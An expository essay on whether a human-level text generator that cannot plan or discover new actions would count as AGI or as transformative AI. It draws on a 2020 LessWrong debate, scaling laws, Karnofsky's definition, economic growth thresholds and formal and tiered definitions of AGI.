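# Transformative AI and AGI: whether a human-level text generator that cannot plan or discover new actions is generally intelligent

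## Where the question came from and the terms it uses

A par-human text generator is a hypothetical computer system that writes as well as a competent person and, by itself, only returns text. Asked for a legal brief, a eulogy or an explanation of the tides, it returns one that an editor would accept. In the case considered here, the system also cannot carry a plan through several years or find kinds of action that nobody gave it in advance. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it would be generally intelligent, partly because "general intelligence" has several definitions. The rest of the disagreement is about facts, because in 2020 nobody knew whether a system could write fluently without being able to plan.

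One answer comes from a comment thread that autumn on LessWrong, a forum for long posts about reasoning and AI. A commenter wrote that a human-level text generator that cannot plan or discover new actions would be "very transformative AI but not AGI".

### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities. It is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on whether it must also be able to act. Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by its effects, as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky developed this definition at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and it leaves open what kind of machine causes the change. Someone can therefore consistently call a system one but not the other.

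An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment over many steps to bring about some outcome. Its action set is the actions open to it at a given moment. The rules of Go give a program its whole action set at every turn, but a person who wants to found a school has no such list, and much of the work is finding out what they could do. Action discovery means finding useful actions that nobody supplied in advance, usually by combining simple actions into a larger, reusable one. Action discovery, planning and pursuing a goal over time are among the agentive capacities, the abilities an agent needs beyond understanding. Autonomy is how far a system operates without a person directing it, and it is separate from these capacities. For example, a company can run a very capable planner and still require an employee to approve each step.

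### Language models and their scaling curves

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, which is a word or fragment of a word, given what came before. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. In training, software runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. To write, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop contains no goal and no record of how the text affected its reader, which is why people doubted that it could amount to an agent.

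Researchers score the predictions with a number called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each true next token, averaged over the whole text. A lower loss is better. A loss of 1.73 means that the model gave the true next token a probability of about 18 per cent, as a geometric average.

OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Its novelty lay more in how users could prompt it to do different tasks than in any one skill. If a prompt contained a few English sentences with their French translations, followed by another English sentence, GPT-3 would continue with a French one, though nobody had trained it specifically to translate. It did small sums the same way, answered trivia questions, and wrote short news articles that readers had trouble telling from human ones. Over longer passages it strayed off topic and contradicted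 itself, and it retained nothing between sessions.

GPT-3 was also the largest of eight models of different sizes that OpenAI had trained and tested on several benchmarks. The forum post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* projected those results to models that did not yet exist. The training loss allowed a cleaner projection because it followed a scaling law. For these models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training lowered the loss by about a tenth.

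*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan et al., October 2020) reported that the pattern extended beyond language. Models of images, video, mathematics and text paired with images improved along similar curves as they grew, and the image models were also useful for classifying images. The paper concluded that scaling laws have important implications for performance, "including on downstream tasks", meaning tasks other than the prediction the models were trained on. This claim is modest, since a loss curve does not directly give a benchmark score, as *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* points out.

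Some readers went much further and concluded that scaling up language models could lead to AGI. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay by a sceptic, sets out their argument before attacking it. On this argument, more computation and data will keep lowering the loss without any new ideas, so somebody will spend the money. The loss might go on falling until only the true randomness of text remains, by which point the model would have captured every pattern in human writing, however hard. The argument gets from there to AGI by claiming that language draws on logic, causal reasoning and knowledge of the world, so a model that predicts it as well as people do must have learned those things about as well as people have. A commenter spelled out this claim in another LessWrong thread, *Where is human level on text prediction*. Gwern (2020), in *Scaling Hypothesis*, took the prospect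 seriously and asked whether the 2020s would bring "sigmoid or singularity", meaning a curve that levels off or one that does not.

The person who opened *Where is human level on text prediction* wanted to know where people stood on the curve, and Gwern worked out an answer. The GPT-3 paper gave the relation

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where L is the loss and C the training computation in petaflop/s-days (one of these is a thousand trillion operations a second, kept up for a day). GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them, which gives the loss of 1.73. Gwern assumed that human performance lay at roughly half that, 0.86, and solved for C. The answer was 2.2 million times the computation of GPT-3. If the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, somebody would get there around 2027, which Gwern thought a little unlikely. If one waited instead for the price to fall by half every 16 months, a run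 that would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020 would come down to $1 billion around 2038.

The extrapolation's weak point is the human level it assumed. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* later reported direct tests in which people did consistently worse than relatively small language models, both at guessing the next token and at assigning probabilities to it. On that evidence, models had already passed the level the extrapolation was trying to predict they would reach. It also means that predicting text as well as a person is different from writing as well as a person. The 2020 discussion did not keep the two separate, although a par-human text generator has to write as well as a person.

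### The exchange under the scaling paper

Gwern (2020) posted a link to the scaling paper on LessWrong on 29 October, the day after it appeared. One commenter asked where human level was on the new graphs, as he had previously asked about text. He had searched the paper for the word "human" and found nothing. The commenter was almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo, since he promised to write a post about persuasion tools "someday soon" and Kokotajlo (2020) published *Persuasion Tools* on 20 November. Its subtitle is a question about AI takeover "without AGI or agency".

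Sammy Martin, a researcher who signs his comments SDM, answered that he did not see how human-level text prediction would lead to human-level ability in general. The two had nearly bet on this during a forecasting tournament. Martin imagined a GPT-6 that was close to human at text but badly deficient in other ways. It would be very strange to talk to, like an articulate amnesiac or a confabulator.

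Martin identified what would be missing using a list of four abilities, which he had taken in an earlier comment from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*: human-like language comprehension, cumulative learning, discovering new action sets, and managing one's own mental activity. If "GPT-N", some future member of the series, reached human level at text, it would have achieved language comprehension. He was unsure about cumulative learning, since he thought the GPT models were making some progress there but might need help from reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model so that its outputs earn more reward. He saw no progress on the other two. That left two breakthroughs, maybe three, and he expected each to be about as hard as language had been. Until then, he thought, GPT-N would be an excellent text generator that could not plan for the long term. It also could not accurately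 be described as having a utility function over states of the external world, that is, a consistent ranking of possible outcomes, with its outputs serving to bring about the higher-ranked ones.

Kokotajlo agreed that the two kinds of human level differ and that the first might come long before the second, but he gave three ways the difference could matter less than Martin supposed. Developers might retrain the predictor as an agent "fairly easily", or make it part of a larger system that became an agent by using something like tree search. The predictor might automate so many jobs, and earn so much, that the resulting investment produced human-level AGI soon after. Or it might be very good at persuasion.

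The proposal about tree search was an early version of what developers now call a scaffold, which is software that calls a language model repeatedly and gives it memory, tools or a search procedure. Kokotajlo's precedent was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing Go and chess. AlphaZero considers a move, then the replies to it, then the replies to those, building a branching tree of possible games. A neural network estimates the chance of winning from positions in the tree, the program passes those estimates back up the branches, and the search concentrates on the moves that look best. The network only makes predictions, but combined with the search it becomes a formidable player. Kokotajlo suggested that a far better predictor, one of text, could become an agent in the same way.

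Martin expected the result to combine "humanlike language comprehension and incredibly dumb agentive behaviour". Go suits tree search because the rules define a small set of actions at each turn. A planner in the real world would face a continuous range of actions, and situations in which the available actions are unknown and keep changing. To pursue a goal that takes a person decades, it would also have to look ahead through millions of primitive steps, each a piece of text sent and a reply received, or approximate this well. He thought building the search would be at least as hard as building the language model inside it. He made an exception for narrow domains with a constrained set of actions and states, where a tree search and a reinforcement-learning wrapper around GPT-N might well produce agentive behaviour. He too gave persuasion as an example.

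Both men called this a probable crux, a point on which the rest of their disagreement depended. Neither had a system to test it on at the time, but developers have since built many.

### Martin's argument in premises

Laid out in steps, the case for "very transformative AI but not AGI" runs as follows.

1. A system can reach human level at language while its other abilities stay well below human level.
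2. Long-term planning and action discovery are separate problems from language, about as hard, and simple additions to a language model will not solve them.
3. A system without those abilities is not generally intelligent.
4. A system with human-level language alone would still change the world greatly.

Kokotajlo granted that human-level language might arrive without the other abilities, although he had earlier worried that it might not. He had suggested, in the thread under his question about text prediction, that predicting internet text was possibly an "HLAGI-complete problem", meaning one that only a human or a human-level AGI could do as well as a human. He had also said that the idea would be refuted if GPT-3 already predicted better than people, in which case the GPT models were probably not fully general and their successors would have massive blind spots. Later tests of people against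 small models come close to that refutation, since the small models were plainly not AGI. The tests slightly support Martin's first premise but don't prove it, because a model can predict tokens very well by picking up an author's vocabulary and punctuation habits without being able to write anything worth reading.

Martin supported the premise by warning that imagination can mislead people here. Language and agentive behaviour have always gone together in human beings, so people asked to picture something with a person's command of language but not the rest of a person's mind tend to picture a human in a box, who could plan an escape but for the moment only types. Martin said that he was trying to correct for this by imagining that the machine might be quite different. The warning is a good reason to distrust the inference from fluent text to a planning mind, but it gives no evidence that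 machines actually have language without planning. The articulate amnesiac is as much a product of imagination as the human in the box. Martin more or less conceded this when he wrote that nobody has a clear idea of how modular intelligence is, and that a text predictor might surprise everyone with humanlike planning.

The dispute was over the second premise. Martin's argument depends on agentive capacities being hard to add. If retraining or a modest scaffold can supply them, the non-agentive text generator might exist for only a few months before somebody adds them, and what to call it in the meantime matters little.

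Hardly anybody in the exchange argued for or against the third premise, that general intelligence requires planning and action discovery. Martin adopted it with Russell's list, and Kokotajlo did not challenge it. Yet the conclusion "not AGI" depends on it entirely. A reader could accept every prediction Martin made about the machine and still say that a system able to explain, translate, diagnose and prove at a human level is generally intelligent but not an agent. Experiments with tree search would not change that reader's mind. Lists like Russell's also change with the state of the field. Martin noted that such a list would have added perception and object recognition thirty years earlier, and efficient logical reasoning from known facts sixty years earlier.

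The two agreed on the fourth premise, at least in wording. Martin thought the predictor could be transformative "in a TAI sense" and could arrive within ten years, and remarked that perhaps they did not disagree so much after all. He later explained that he meant transformative like nuclear power or nuclear weapons, not like a new Industrial Revolution. The standard sense of TAI requires a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so on Martin's clarification his text generator is neither AGI nor, strictly, TAI. Kokotajlo's route through automation and investment does reach that scale, but it passes through human-level AGI first, which leaves open how much the text generator could do alone.

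## Transformative AI: a definition by effects

Martin and Kokotajlo both thought that a text generator might be transformative, but the word covers changes of very different sizes. Karnofsky (2016) had set a high threshold in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority, and he wanted to know how large the effects of AI could conceivably be. He compared them with the most significant developments he could think of, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which he thought had each changed civilisation fundamentally and permanently.

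His rough definition, AI "that precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either revolution, leaves a great deal to judgement. He therefore added a detailed version, under which AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- Science: AI systems could perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology, and people eventually credit that technology with being the main driver of a transition of this size.
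- Jobs: AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, or both.
- AI-centric technology: surveillance, autonomous weapons or something else built mainly on AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

Neither version strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

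Neither version mentions human-level intelligence. Karnofsky left it out because AI could have enormous effects by outperforming people in a few fields, even if it lacked many other human abilities. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Another is AI that greatly expands surveillance by taking over the interpretation of huge amounts of data, though he thought whether this counted would depend on the details. He wanted the term to include such cases because their benefits and risks might differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, partly because he saw many possible routes to it, some of which did not require replicating most of what a human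 brain does.

For AGI he used Wikipedia's definition at the time, a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Such a machine would probably meet the jobs condition and so count as transformative AI under his definition, which also allows for transformative AI that isn't AGI.

Most readers underestimated the scale of change implied by the comparison with the industrial revolution. In a later note, Open Philanthropy attributed this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the first industrial revolution than at any other time, including around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, and the second and third industrial revolutions. Electricity, which powered the second industrial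 revolution, would not be transformative enough on its own to meet this standard.

### Karnofsky's conditions and the text generator

A human-level text generator that cannot plan would almost certainly fail the science condition, since scientists choose their problems and keep projects going for years. The jobs condition is less clear, because it concerns tasks, and much paid work consists of writing something on request. But the machine has to work unaided, so something other than a person must decide what needs writing next and notice when a plan has gone wrong. The condition on AI-centric technology does not require unaided work. Machine-written persuasion might meet it by reshaping politics everywhere, but only if the change were as large as industrialisation, which is a very demanding requirement.

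Karnofsky's rough definition is easier to meet because people can do the planning. Suppose scientists ran the projects and the text generator supplied the hypotheses, experimental designs and write-ups. If research sped up enough to bring about the transition, the text generator would be transformative without being an agent. This could happen only if the planning left to people did not slow the whole process down too much.

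### Levels of transformation

Martin was claiming less than this. In his clarification he distinguished "transformative" from "radically transformative", as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had proposed the year before in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019). They had noticed that writers used "transformative" for anything from AI's existing effects on business to a new industrial revolution. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* describes much the same range.

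Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone made irreversibility the core of transformative change. For example, knowing how to use nuclear weapons has permanently changed warfare. A transformative change must also affect an important part of society, which rules out the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, even though it is very hard to replace. They graded changes by how much of society they reach (generality), how basic the affected parts of life are (fundamentality), and how large and sudden they are (extremity).

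The 2019 version has two levels, and the lower one includes changes to a single important domain. A later version adds a separate level for these changes, called narrowly transformative AI.

| Level | Change required | Historical examples | Possible AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change, mostly in one important domain | Nuclear weapons | Drone swarms in warfare |
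| Transformative | Irreversible change across most of society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine, nuclear power | Learning algorithms used in most sectors for work and decisions |
| Radically transformative | Very general, fundamental and extreme change, visible as a break in measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | AI that can do most human jobs |

Martin's comparison was with nuclear power or weapons, and these belong to different levels. Nuclear weapons suddenly and fundamentally changed how great powers deal with one another, but they affected much less of ordinary life than electricity did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone class nuclear power with electricity as a general purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through the economy and leads to further inventions. (This seems generous to nuclear power.)

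Whether "very transformative AI but not AGI" is plausible depends on the level of transformation meant. It is easy to believe at the narrow level, since a machine that wrote persuasively and cheaply could permanently change election campaigns without planning anything. It is also believable at the middle level, since electricity has no goals and people found the uses for it. Karnofsky's threshold is the radical level, and Martin did not claim that his text generator would reach it.

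### Thresholds that economists can measure

Comparisons with history are hard to check against data, so economists have tried to restate them in terms of growth, wages and speed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) adopts Karnofsky's definition and adds that the transition occurs over a much shorter time. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative if it breaks one or both of two long-run patterns in industrialised countries: a fairly stable growth rate of output per person and a fairly stable labour share of income.

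In the 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would break both, even without automating research. When the number of workers is fixed, each additional machine adds less to output than the one before because there are fewer workers per machine. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, this limit disappears and investment alone can keep growth high. Most of the income then goes to the owners of the machines.

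*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, models milder cases. In its three scenarios, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive tasks up to 2030. The paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. In the modest one, output in 2030 is 1.6 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, and in the substantial one it is 8.3 per cent higher. The paper reserves the phrase "transformative effects" for the extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is then 32 per cent higher than without AI and growing at 15 per cent a year, while labour's share of income has fallen from 60 to 45 per cent. If this lasted, neither of Trammell and Korinek's regularities would hold.

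To see what growth of 15 per cent implies, take an economy with an output of 100. At 2 per cent a year, it produces 122 after ten years. At 15 per cent it produces

100 × 1.15^10 ≈ 405

An economy growing at 2 per cent would take about 70 years to grow that much. The ten-year figure is an extrapolation. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because they leave out advances in robotics.

A fourfold rise in ten years would not prove that growth had changed permanently. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks are complements, so that more of one kind of work is a poor substitute for another (in technical terms, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5). Consider a simplified version of their economy in which people do all the work at first. AI then makes some tasks free, and everyone who did them moves to the remaining ones. If the free tasks had accounted for a share s of spending, output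 is multiplied by

1 / (1 − s)²

If s is one half, output quadruples. It doubles because twice as many people work on the remaining tasks, and doubles again because the free tasks no longer limit output. Spread over a decade, this is growth of about 15 per cent a year, after which growth returns to its old rate. A text generator could in principle produce such a gain, though the tasks it could not do would limit the gain's size. A threshold on the scale of the industrial revolution therefore has to specify how long the growth must last as well as how fast it must be.

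Output is also only one kind of effect. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists growth as one of nine major challenges. The others include decision-making power, information flows and human well-being. Surveillance that entrenched a dictatorship for centuries could satisfy Karnofsky's definition with hardly any effect on gross domestic product (GDP). GDP can mislead even as a measure of material prosperity. Trammell argues in a separate essay that general-purpose robots able to build copies of themselves could make prosperity grow explosively while measured GDP does not, or the reverse. Daron Acemoglu, who expects modest gains in the near term, has warned that cost savings are not the same as welfare gains, according to the survey of the field in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026). A growth threshold is a useful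 test of whether the economy has been transformed, but Karnofsky's definition covers more than economic change.

### Difficulties with a definition by effects

It is unclear whether "transformative AI" refers to one system or to AI as a whole. Martin was describing one machine, but Karnofsky wrote of "AI systems" in the plural, and no single machine caused the industrial revolution. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI as a "suite" of algorithms, which allows for many separate services changing the economy together even if none does much alone.

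The best reply is to treat AI as a whole as what transforms society, and to call a single system transformative only if it is the most significant driver of the change. One test is whether the transition would have happened at about the same time without the system. But the answer depends on how many later consequences one attributes to the system. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe steam power as the initial driver of the industrial revolution, yet they place individual technologies of this kind a level below the revolution itself. Kokotajlo's investment route raises the same problem. If a text generator's earnings led to AGI, the text generator was certainly a cause of what AGI then did, but by that reasoning the transistor was too. It seems sensible to count only the effects that come before the next major breakthrough, which excludes anything AGI does later from a text generator's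 effects.

Another difficulty is that definitions differ on whether a system counts as transformative if nobody uses it. A company could build a machine able to do most of the world's work and then keep it switched off, or a government could forbid its use. The machine would not be transformative under Karnofsky's rough definition, because it has not precipitated anything, but it would meet the jobs condition, which concerns what AI systems are capable of. Several later writers explicitly defined transformative AI by its potential. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes the words "if implemented", and the research group Epoch uses "if deployed widely", as Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* reports. Convergence Analysis also distinguishes the date when developers create transformative AI from the date when it transforms society.

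A conditional definition with two dates works well for the unused machine, especially if it specifies the cost of running the system, as Karnofsky's jobs condition does. It works less well for surveillance, because "if deployed widely" assumes the necessary political conditions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think politics matters more than technology in determining whether surveillance ends dissent in authoritarian states.

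Defining transformative AI by its potential also comes close to defining it by its abilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* requires unaided machines to perform every economically valuable task better than people. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and refers to millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in nearly every cognitive domain. If transformative AI means anything like this, "transformative AI but not AGI" is close to a contradiction. A definition by potential avoids this only if it keeps Karnofsky's principle that no particular human ability is required.

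The definition is also hard to apply before the effects occur. Open Philanthropy suggests that by 1810 the effects of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed, although most of them had not yet happened. An economist in 1810 who waited for a sharp change in the growth figures would have concluded that nothing transformative was happening. Korinek and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty today. The effects of AI on employment have been fairly muted so far, which is consistent with both a modest future and the start of an extreme one, and their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

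*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues the sceptical case. Productivity growth has slowed in most industrialised countries for decades, perhaps because inventors have already made the easier discoveries. If so, progress from AI might slow too. The paper notes that Acemoglu limited his analysis to ten years and doubted longer forecasts. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede part of this, accepting that we can only hypothesise about which systems would reach which level.

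One reply is that transformative AI can be forecast from what systems can already do. An employer can find out whether a system does a job unaided, and at what cost, as soon as the system exists. Convergence Analysis therefore recommends tracking the fraction of current tasks that AI automates. This makes part of the definition testable early, but predicting a transformed society from automated tasks still requires an economic model, and the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues show how much the result depends on the assumptions. The two halves of Martin's phrase also differ in when they can be tested. As soon as somebody built his text generator, researchers could test whether it can plan, but for years afterwards they could only estimate the probability that it would prove transformative.

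## Definitions of AGI with and without agency

Martin's text generator would fail a test of planning, but whether that stops it from being AGI depends on the definition. Some definitions require a system to act, or to act without supervision. Others require only abilities that an examiner could check by asking the system questions.

Early definitions of AGI required the ability to act. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could stand in for human intelligence in nearly any operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently suggested the same name in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition, published by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin in 2007,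 required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. The human-level text generator meets neither definition, because most operations involve planning and a machine that only answers when prompted has little self-control.

### Success in an action-reward loop

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed that sentence as a formula, which is the most precise definition that involves acting.

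At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action from a finite set. In one example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can find a better policy. The rewards define the goal, so nobody has to explain the task in words, much as a trainer can teach a dog with treats.

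An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
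- V(π, μ) is the value that the agent earns in the environment, meaning the total reward it can expect.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to specify counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.
- Υ (upsilon) is the weighted total.

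There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is the best. For example, if an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but examiners would not accept that answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

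A text generator's score depends heavily on the formula's weights. A realistic human conversation would take an enormous program to specify, so the formula gives it almost no weight compared with simple games like guessing coin flips. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It plays chess superbly but does nothing else, so it scores below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. A machine that wrote like a novelist but could not learn simple reward games would also score badly. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking depends partly on the programming language used to measure program length. A language with English built in would give the text generator a much better score.

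Nothing in the formula requires planning, but planning pays. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. In cycle k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb for a reward of 0 and collect 2^(−k) for sliding down in the cycle after the climb. An agent that looks only at the next reward will always rest, and starting from the first cycle it earns

1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/16

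An agent that looks two cycles ahead will climb and slide in turn, earning

1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

which is more than five times as much. They also took care not to limit how far ahead an agent should look. The usual method in reinforcement learning is to shrink each future reward by a fixed percentage per step, but with a shrinkage of 5 per cent an agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and for any such horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. This is why they capped the total reward instead.

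Whether an agent has to discover new actions also depends on what counts as an action. The agent's basic actions form a fixed list, so it never has to find a new basic action. But if the basic actions are keystrokes, the agent has to find the combination of keystrokes that makes up each useful email.

Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence does not require an agent to have inner goals, although their statement that intelligence takes effect when an agent actively pursues an objective sounds like such a requirement. Their examples of agents include a procedure that prints the digits of a number, a machine that acts at random, and a person pressing buttons. To score a text generator, a tester would write out the interaction history as text, ask for a continuation, and read the next action from it.

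Suppose an environment has two levers, one of which pays 0.8 on average and the other 0.3. A language model has learned from records of people who pulled the better lever 60 per cent of the time and the worse one 40 per cent, and it imitates them faithfully. Its average reward is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

Pulling levers at random would earn 0.55. Now take a system that learns to maximise its reward by trying each lever 50 times and then staying with the one that has paid more. Over 1,000 pulls it averages about

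(100 × 0.55 + 900 × 0.80) / 1,000 = 0.775

and in longer games it approaches 0.80. (To respect the cap on total reward, let each of the 1,000 pulls pay a thousandth of these amounts. The two systems then earn totals of 0.60 and 0.775.)

The imitator has no goal and still earns 0.60. It earns less than the learner because it ignores its own results. This is due as much to the records it learned from as to imitation, since most people would notice which lever paid and would not keep to 60/40 for hundreds of pulls. A model that accurately predicted what a sensible person would do next, given the results so far, would also change levers and earn nearly as much as the learner. An imitator's score therefore depends on whether it also imitates how people learn.

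The formula therefore gives the human-level text generator a score, but it has no threshold above which a system counts as AGI. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would fall on the scale, and suspected that humans might not score especially well because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. No one can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

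### Autonomy as part of the definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A human-level text generator does not meet this definition, because it is not autonomous and it matches competent people without outperforming them. The charter does not mention planning, though it is hard to see how a system could do most paid work without it.

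Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions in *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper. They liked the charter's focus on what a system can do rather than how it does it. But they objected that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear economic value, and that the definition seems to require someone to deploy the system. Some definitions of transformative AI share the second problem.

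In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, takes AGI to mean autonomous general intelligence, a system that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent. He treats a system with only two of these properties as a different and more controllable kind of thing. The text generator may be intelligent and, at least within language, general, but it is not AGI on this reading because it acts only when prompted.

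Two of the other proposals that Morris and colleagues review test for agency through tasks. Mustafa Suleyman's "artificial capable intelligence" is a system that can complete complex, multi-step tasks in the open world. His test is to give an AI $100,000 and see whether it can turn it into $1 million over several months. The text generator could write an impressive business plan, but someone else would have to notice problems such as a supplier going bankrupt. Gary Marcus defines AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability" at least comparable to a person's. Of his five tasks, understanding a novel would suit the text generator, but cooking in an arbitrary kitchen would not. "Resourcefulness" is about as close as any of these definitions comes to action discovery, which means finding an action that nobody listed, such as using a wine bottle when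 the kitchen has no rolling pin.

### Planning ability and autonomy

"Autonomous" can describe what a system is able to do or what it is allowed to do, and people often confuse the two meanings when they argue about AGI. Planning is the ability to work out a sequence of steps towards a goal and revise it when something goes wrong. Autonomy is closer to a permission, which an engineer can quickly extend or withdraw without changing the system's abilities.

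A system can have autonomy without any ability to plan, just as a capable planner may need approval for every step. A thermostat runs a boiler all winter without supervision. If a small company let the par-human text generator answer all its email without human review, the generator would have plenty of autonomy but would still be unable to carry a project through to the following year.

Confusing a system's ability to plan with how much it is allowed to do on its own leads to mistakes in both directions. Someone who has only seen a system answer single questions may conclude that it cannot plan, although its developer may never have let it run for longer. And a company that advertises a newly autonomous agent may only have removed the step at which a person approves each action.

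The phrase "highly autonomous" in the charter could mean that a system works without supervision or that it is able to. The second reading, which treats autonomy as an ability, is more sensible. Under the first, a regulator could stop a system from being an AGI by requiring human approval for every decision, without changing its code. Even on the second reading, a system that can plan and has permission to act might rarely start anything unasked. Burnell and colleagues call such tendencies "propensities" and leave them out of their list of cognitive abilities.

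### Separate scales for performance and autonomy

Morris and colleagues avoid ambiguity by rating performance and autonomy on separate scales. The performance scale compares how well a system does with how well people who have the relevant skill do. The autonomy scale describes how the system and its users share the work.

| Level | Performance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | No AI: a person does everything |
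| 1 | Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Tool: a person controls the task and automates small parts of it |
| 2 | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Consultant: the AI does substantial work, but only on request |
| 3 | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Collaborator: person and AI set goals and divide tasks together |
| 4 | Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Expert: the AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the work |
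| 5 | Superhuman: better than everyone | Agent: the AI is fully autonomous |

A system's capability does not determine its autonomy, or the reverse. A car that can drive itself anywhere would be highly autonomous but still narrow, and a driving instructor might prefer a car with no automation. Better performance makes higher levels of autonomy workable, or "unlocks" them in the paper's term, but people still choose whether to use them. The paper concludes that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy".

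The scale measures generality as well as performance. A general system reaches a given level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A Competent AGI, the level closest to most people's idea of AGI, would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues list some abilities that a test should cover, including language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence and creativity. Planning is not on the list, though they did not mean the list to be complete.

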